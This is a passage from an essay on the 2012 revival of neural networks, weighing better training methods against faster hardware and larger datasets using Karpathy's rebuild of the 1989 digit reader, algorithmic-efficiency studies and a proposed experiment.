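| 2007 | most data have no labels | learning very slow with several hidden layers | poor local optima |
| 2012 | hundreds of times too small | thousands of times too slow | networks too small, starting weights not sensible |
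| 2015 | thousands of times too small | millions of times too slow | bad starting weights, wrong activation function |

The 2007 row comes from Hinton's (2007) conference tutorial *Deep Belief Nets*, and the 2012 row comes from the course slides for *Neural Networks for Machine Learning* by Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues. Between 2010 and 2013, other researchers trained deep networks from random weights of a suitable size, so pretraining no longer looked essential. In his 2012 lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Hinton said that gradients had tended to vanish because the starting weights were usually too small.

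He did not completely discard the older account. The 2015 slides, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, still list poor local optima among the faults of backpropagation, but describe them as often quite good, though far from the best a deep network could reach.

His factors are rough, and they differ partly because the 2012 list concerns the 1990s and the 2015 list concerns 1986. A speedup of "millions" is about right for the 1980s, but "thousands" was too low for the 1990s, because the graphics cards that trained the 2012 ImageNet network were about 70,000 times as fast as a typical processor of 1998. The ImageNet contest had about 165 times as many training images as the 1989 postcode reader, and each image was much larger.

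Hinton did not try to estimate how much each of the four problems mattered, which would take an experiment that changes one thing at a time.

### The 1989 network with modern methods

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the postcode reader that LeCun's group had trained in 1989, then added methods its designers did not have. He believed the original images were lost, so he shrank MNIST digits to 16 by 16 pixels and used 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing. He also had to guess some details, such as how the second layer connected to the first. His copy misread 82 test digits, compared with 102 for the original. It trained in 90 seconds on a laptop, compared with three days in 1989.

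Each row of the table keeps the changes in the rows above it.

| Change | Passes through the images | Training errors | Test errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 45 | 82 |
| Cross-entropy as the measure of error, no tanh on the outputs | 23 | 0 | 87 |
| AdamW in place of plain gradient descent | 23 | 0 | 72 |
| Training images shifted by up to one pixel | 60 | 123 | 43 |
| Dropout, and ReLUs in place of tanh | 80 | 106 | 32 |

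Cross-entropy penalises the network according to how little probability it gave to the right answer. AdamW adjusts the step size for each weight using its recent gradients and shrinks the weights slightly.

The first two changes made the network fit its training images perfectly but removed only 10 test errors. Karpathy removed the other 40 by shifting the images and adding dropout, both of which make overfitting harder. More passes through the original images did not help much, and neither did changing tanh to ReLU on its own.

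This network's errors came mainly from having too little data, which shifted images and dropout partly made up for. The two technical mistakes on Hinton's list don't explain the errors, because the network's designers had already scaled the starting weights to the number of inputs to each unit, and its three hidden layers trained well with tanh.

Karpathy also tried the 1989 methods on 50,000 images, about seven times as many, with 100 passes.

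| Test errors | 7,291 training images | 50,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of 1989 | 82 | 54 |
| Modern methods | 32 | 24 |

Modern methods alone left 39 per cent of the errors, and more data alone left 66 per cent. If the two effects were independent, using both would leave about 21 errors. It left 24, and chance could easily explain the difference.

In 1989, improving the methods would also have taken less computing time than adding data. Karpathy estimated that his improved training would have taken almost 12 days on the original workstation. The run with 50,000 images and the old methods showed the network five million digits, 30 times as many as in 1989, which would have taken about three months. Someone would also have had to label the extra digits.

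This is good evidence that a small network of 1989 could have been much better without a faster computer. Karpathy seems to have judged his changes by the test errors, which may make the final figure look slightly too good, but that would not explain a fall from 82 errors to 32.

With only 9,760 adjustable numbers, the network was too small to test much else. Karpathy pointed out that residual connections and normalisation matter mainly in much larger networks. He tried weight normalisation, a related method, and saw no substantial gain. A miniature transformer of about the same size did worse than the convolutional network. Because he never changed the size of the network, the experiment can't show whether the 1989 methods would have worked in one with millions of weights. He expected that further large gains would need a bigger network and, in 1989, would soon have needed a bigger computer.

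### The computing needed to match the 2012 network

Another way to separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger machines is to fix a level of performance and count the arithmetic needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used the performance of AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest. They trained later networks until each put the right category among its top five guesses for 79.1 per cent of the pictures, which was AlexNet's score in their tests.

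| Network | Reduction in passes | Reduction in operations per pass | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| ShuffleNet, second version | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet used more than twice as many operations per pass as AlexNet but needed only one eleventh as many passes to match its accuracy. By 2019 the computing needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Moore's law, the traditional rate of improvement in computer chips, would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same period. Hernandez and Brown credited batch normalisation, residual connections, sparser connections, automated searches for good designs, and better choices of network size. They couldn't get ShuffleNet to learn without batch normalisation.

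Dividing the training times estimated earlier for AlexNet by 44 shows what the methods of 2019 would have meant for older computers.

| Machine | AlexNet | Same accuracy with 2019 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Sun workstation, 1989 | 58,000 years | 1,300 years |
| 200 MHz processor, 1998 | 1,100 years | 25 years |
| Ordinary processor, 2010 | 20 years | 5 to 6 months |
| One graphics card, 2010 | 6 months | 4 days |

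The right-hand column is optimistic because it assumes old machines would have run the newer designs as efficiently as AlexNet. Even so, nobody could have matched AlexNet on a single computer in the 1990s. Hardware improved by a factor of about four million from 1989 to 2012, while seven years of better methods brought a 44-fold improvement.

The figure of 44 depends on how one counts. AlexNet reached almost its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and counting only those 62 would reduce the gain to 30. Lowering the learning rate smoothly instead of in sudden steps often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks two- to fourfold.

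Hernandez and Brown thought they had probably underestimated overall progress. Their count starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out the improvements that made AlexNet possible. No earlier system had matched its accuracy, and nobody knows how much computing an earlier design would have needed to do so. If a design can never reach that accuracy, the ratio is infinite, as it is for the version of Inception with sigmoids and no normalisation, which never did better than chance.

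Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) uses statistics to divide ImageNet progress among methods, computing and data. Its Shapley values average the improvement from adding each factor over every possible order of adding them. In Karpathy's experiment, modern methods removed 50 errors when added before the extra data and 30 when added after it, an average of 40. The extra data removed 28 errors when added first and 8 when added second, an average of 18. The two averages add up to the 58 errors removed in total.

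Erdil and Besiroglu found that better methods had been about as important as more computing power for progress on ImageNet. They estimated that methods halved the computing needed every nine months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Over seven years, halving every nine months cuts the computing needed by a factor of about 650, while halving every 25 months cuts it by a factor of about 10, so their result is compatible with a factor of 44 and with many others.

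Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) gave computing a larger share of the credit in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. In their analysis of published networks, computing power explained 43 per cent of the variation in ImageNet performance, and adding the date explained another 12 per cent. The date is a rough measure of methods, since papers from the same year may use very different ones.

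### Gains that appear only in large networks

Recent studies of language models suggest that some of the most important methods help only in large networks. A researcher with a small computer can't discover the value of such methods.

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) sorted methods into those that help at every scale and those that help mainly with a lot of computing. They tested some of each in two sizes of a small language model. The methods that help at every scale, such as layer normalisation, together improved the model as much as up to 3.5 times more computing would have. The methods they expected to need scale made the smaller model worse and left the larger one about as good as the baseline.

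In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how the gains from better methods grow. An earlier estimate had put the total improvement in language-model methods between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues started with an LSTM network and added the main improvements made since. Together, the changes they tested in small models cut the computation needed by a factor of only 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

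The saving from replacing LSTMs with transformers grew with scale. It was about 8-fold for an easy target, 29-fold for a harder one, and an estimated 77-fold at the computing budgets of 2017. Extrapolating to 2023 gave a total gain of 3,360-fold from all methods. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that gain came from the move to transformers and a better rule for dividing a computing budget between a larger network and more training data. Gains from the many smaller improvements did not seem to depend on scale.

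Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the experiments behind this extrapolation stopped about five orders of magnitude short of the budgets in question. The evidence that transformers improved more steeply within the measured range is stronger than the evidence for the factor of 3,360. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledged that better settings for the LSTMs might narrow the gap.

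Data can matter more than design even in recent models. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) describes an experiment that combined a training recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a public text collection from each year, using several amounts of computation. At the largest amount, better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0 and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, as in Karpathy's table. But the experimenters warned against concluding that recipes mattered little, because many improvements were valuable mainly for keeping training stable in much larger models.

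Better methods and faster computers also depended on each other before 2012. Changing to ReLUs brought little benefit to a network with three hidden layers, but without improvements of this kind, deeper networks would still have failed on faster computers, only sooner. Faster computers also let researchers find out which improvements worked. Measuring methods only by the computing they save at a fixed accuracy misses both effects.

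### When the ingredients arrived

The revival of neural networks could not have begun until every essential ingredient existed. The table compares the year each ingredient first appeared with the year it became prominent in neural-network research.

| Ingredient | First available | Prominent |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 1964 | 1980s |
| ReLU | 1969 | 2010 |
| Backpropagation | 1970 | 1986 |
| Convolutional network trained by backpropagation | 1989 | 2012 |
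| Starting weights scaled to the number of inputs to each unit | 1989 | 2010 |
| Random noise in the weights, a relative of dropout | 1990 | 2012, as dropout |
| Training on distorted images | by 1998 | 2003 |
| General programming on graphics cards | 2007 | about 2010 |
| More than a million labelled photographs | 2009 | 2010 |

Nearly all the methods were available by 1998, but easily programmable graphics cards came only in 2007 and ImageNet in 2009. According to Thompson and colleagues, deep-learning models in 2009 were still "too slow for large-scale applications". Moving them to graphics cards made them 5 to 15 times as fast at first, and more than 35 times as fast by 2012.

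The dates of first publication make the older methods look more established than they were, because publishing a formula does not show that it matters. In 1998 nobody had shown that this particular combination could train a large network on photographs, and somebody would have had to pick these ideas out of hundreds of others.

### The argument that the revival was barely late

On this view, neural networks came back almost as soon as they could. A neural network won the ImageNet contest only three years after the dataset appeared, and a 1998 processor could not have achieved that result even with the methods of 2019.

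Smaller successes, such as the MNIST record Simard's team set with a convolutional network in 2003, persuaded few researchers to give up other methods. If they needed to see a wide margin on a hard problem, the end of the gap depended on when somebody could train a large network on photographs. Hinton took this view in his 2012 lecture, calling the obstacle "a practical limitation not a theoretical one".

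Some of the best methods, such as residual connections, would have been hard for researchers to find earlier because they bring almost no benefit in networks as shallow as those of the 1990s.

### The argument that it was years late

The argument that better methods ended the gap starts with handwritten digit recognition. Karpathy's improvements would have run on the computer used in 1989, and some were simple enough to program in an afternoon. With dropout, a network without convolution made about as few errors on undistorted MNIST digits as the support vector machine of 1995. If researchers had known about dropout in the 1990s, the support vector machine would have lost its clearest advantage over such networks.

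Speed would still have been a problem for the larger networks. On a 200 MHz processor, one pass through the MNIST digits with 800 hidden units would have taken nearly five hours, so 100 passes would have taken almost three weeks. That was slow but possible, and the Cireşan group's results suggest that somebody could have shown several years before 2010 that deep plain networks worked on digits.

Photographs needed far more computing power, but people could have bought it. The blogger Dynomight calculated that BlueGene/L, the fastest supercomputer from 2004 to 2008, could have trained the 2019 language model GPT-2 in about 41 days. By the same calculation, AlexNet would have taken 23 minutes. No real program reaches a machine's top speed, but even at 1 per cent of that speed, training AlexNet would have taken less than two days. The Decoder's *GPT-4 could have been trained on 2012 GPUs* describes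 a simulator whose results suggest that cost would have been the main obstacle to training much later models on old hardware.

The BlueGene/L supercomputer cost $290 million and belonged to a nuclear weapons laboratory. Dynomight argues that nobody used such a machine for language models because nobody knew how to improve them, what that would cost or how good they could become. Cheaper computing allowed more experiments, promising results attracted more people and money, and these produced better ideas. Computers were too slow, but if a lack of confidence also slowed this cycle, the dismissal of neural networks helped delay their revival.

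Labelled photographs could also have come earlier. The web already held plenty of pictures by the early 2000s, and collecting them took labour more than new technology. But few people had reason to label a million photographs when existing methods could not use them.

The likely delay therefore depends on the problem. For digits it was probably at least several years, and perhaps a decade or more, because the missing methods needed no new machines. For photographs it was probably no more than two or three years for a university group with ordinary funds, though a rich sponsor with unusual faith in the idea might have succeeded in the mid-2000s. Since photographs changed most researchers' minds, faster machines and larger datasets probably set the date of the revival, while better methods determined whether a network could use them.

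### An experiment that could settle more of it

Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would best separate these explanations. It would vary the methods, network size and amount of data independently, much as the 2026 language-model experiment did with recipes and text.

The experimenters would test four sets of methods: those of the 1989 postcode reader, those recommended in 1998, those of AlexNet, and those of 2015 with normalisation and residual connections. With each set, they would train networks of about 10,000, 100,000, one million, ten million and 60 million weights, with several depths at each size. The datasets would contain 7,000, 60,000 and 1.2 million photographs, with a parallel series for digits. The experimenters would train every network until its error stopped improving, and would also record the error at fixed computing budgets that match the machines of 1989, 1998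 and 2010.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| With enough data, large networks do almost as well with the 1989 methods as with the 2015 ones | Machines and data ended the gap |
| The 2015 methods do much better even with the networks, data and computing budgets of the 1990s | The revival could have come years earlier |
| The 2015 methods do better only in large networks | Researchers with old machines could not have discovered their value, so the delay was short |
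| The 1989 methods stop improving as networks grow, however much data they get | Faster machines alone would not have ended the gap |

The last two results could occur together. The experimenters would also need to record training errors, because a large network that fails on its training images has a different problem from one that overfits.

Tuning would be the hardest part. Researchers today know how to set up modern networks, but a careless choice of learning rate could make the 1989 methods look worse than they were. Each set of methods would need the same number of tuning attempts and several runs from different starting weights. Computing time would not be a serious obstacle, since two graphics cards from 2012 could train the largest AlexNet-style network in about a week.

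The experiment could show what the old methods were capable of, but not whether people in 1995 would have thought of the right combination. Hernandez and Brown considered a similar question, what an elite team in 2012 could have done with far more computing, and said the answer could not be observed. They suggested it could be approximated by giving the problem to talented physicists and mathematicians who knew nothing of modern machine learning and keeping recent results from them, but this would be very expensive.
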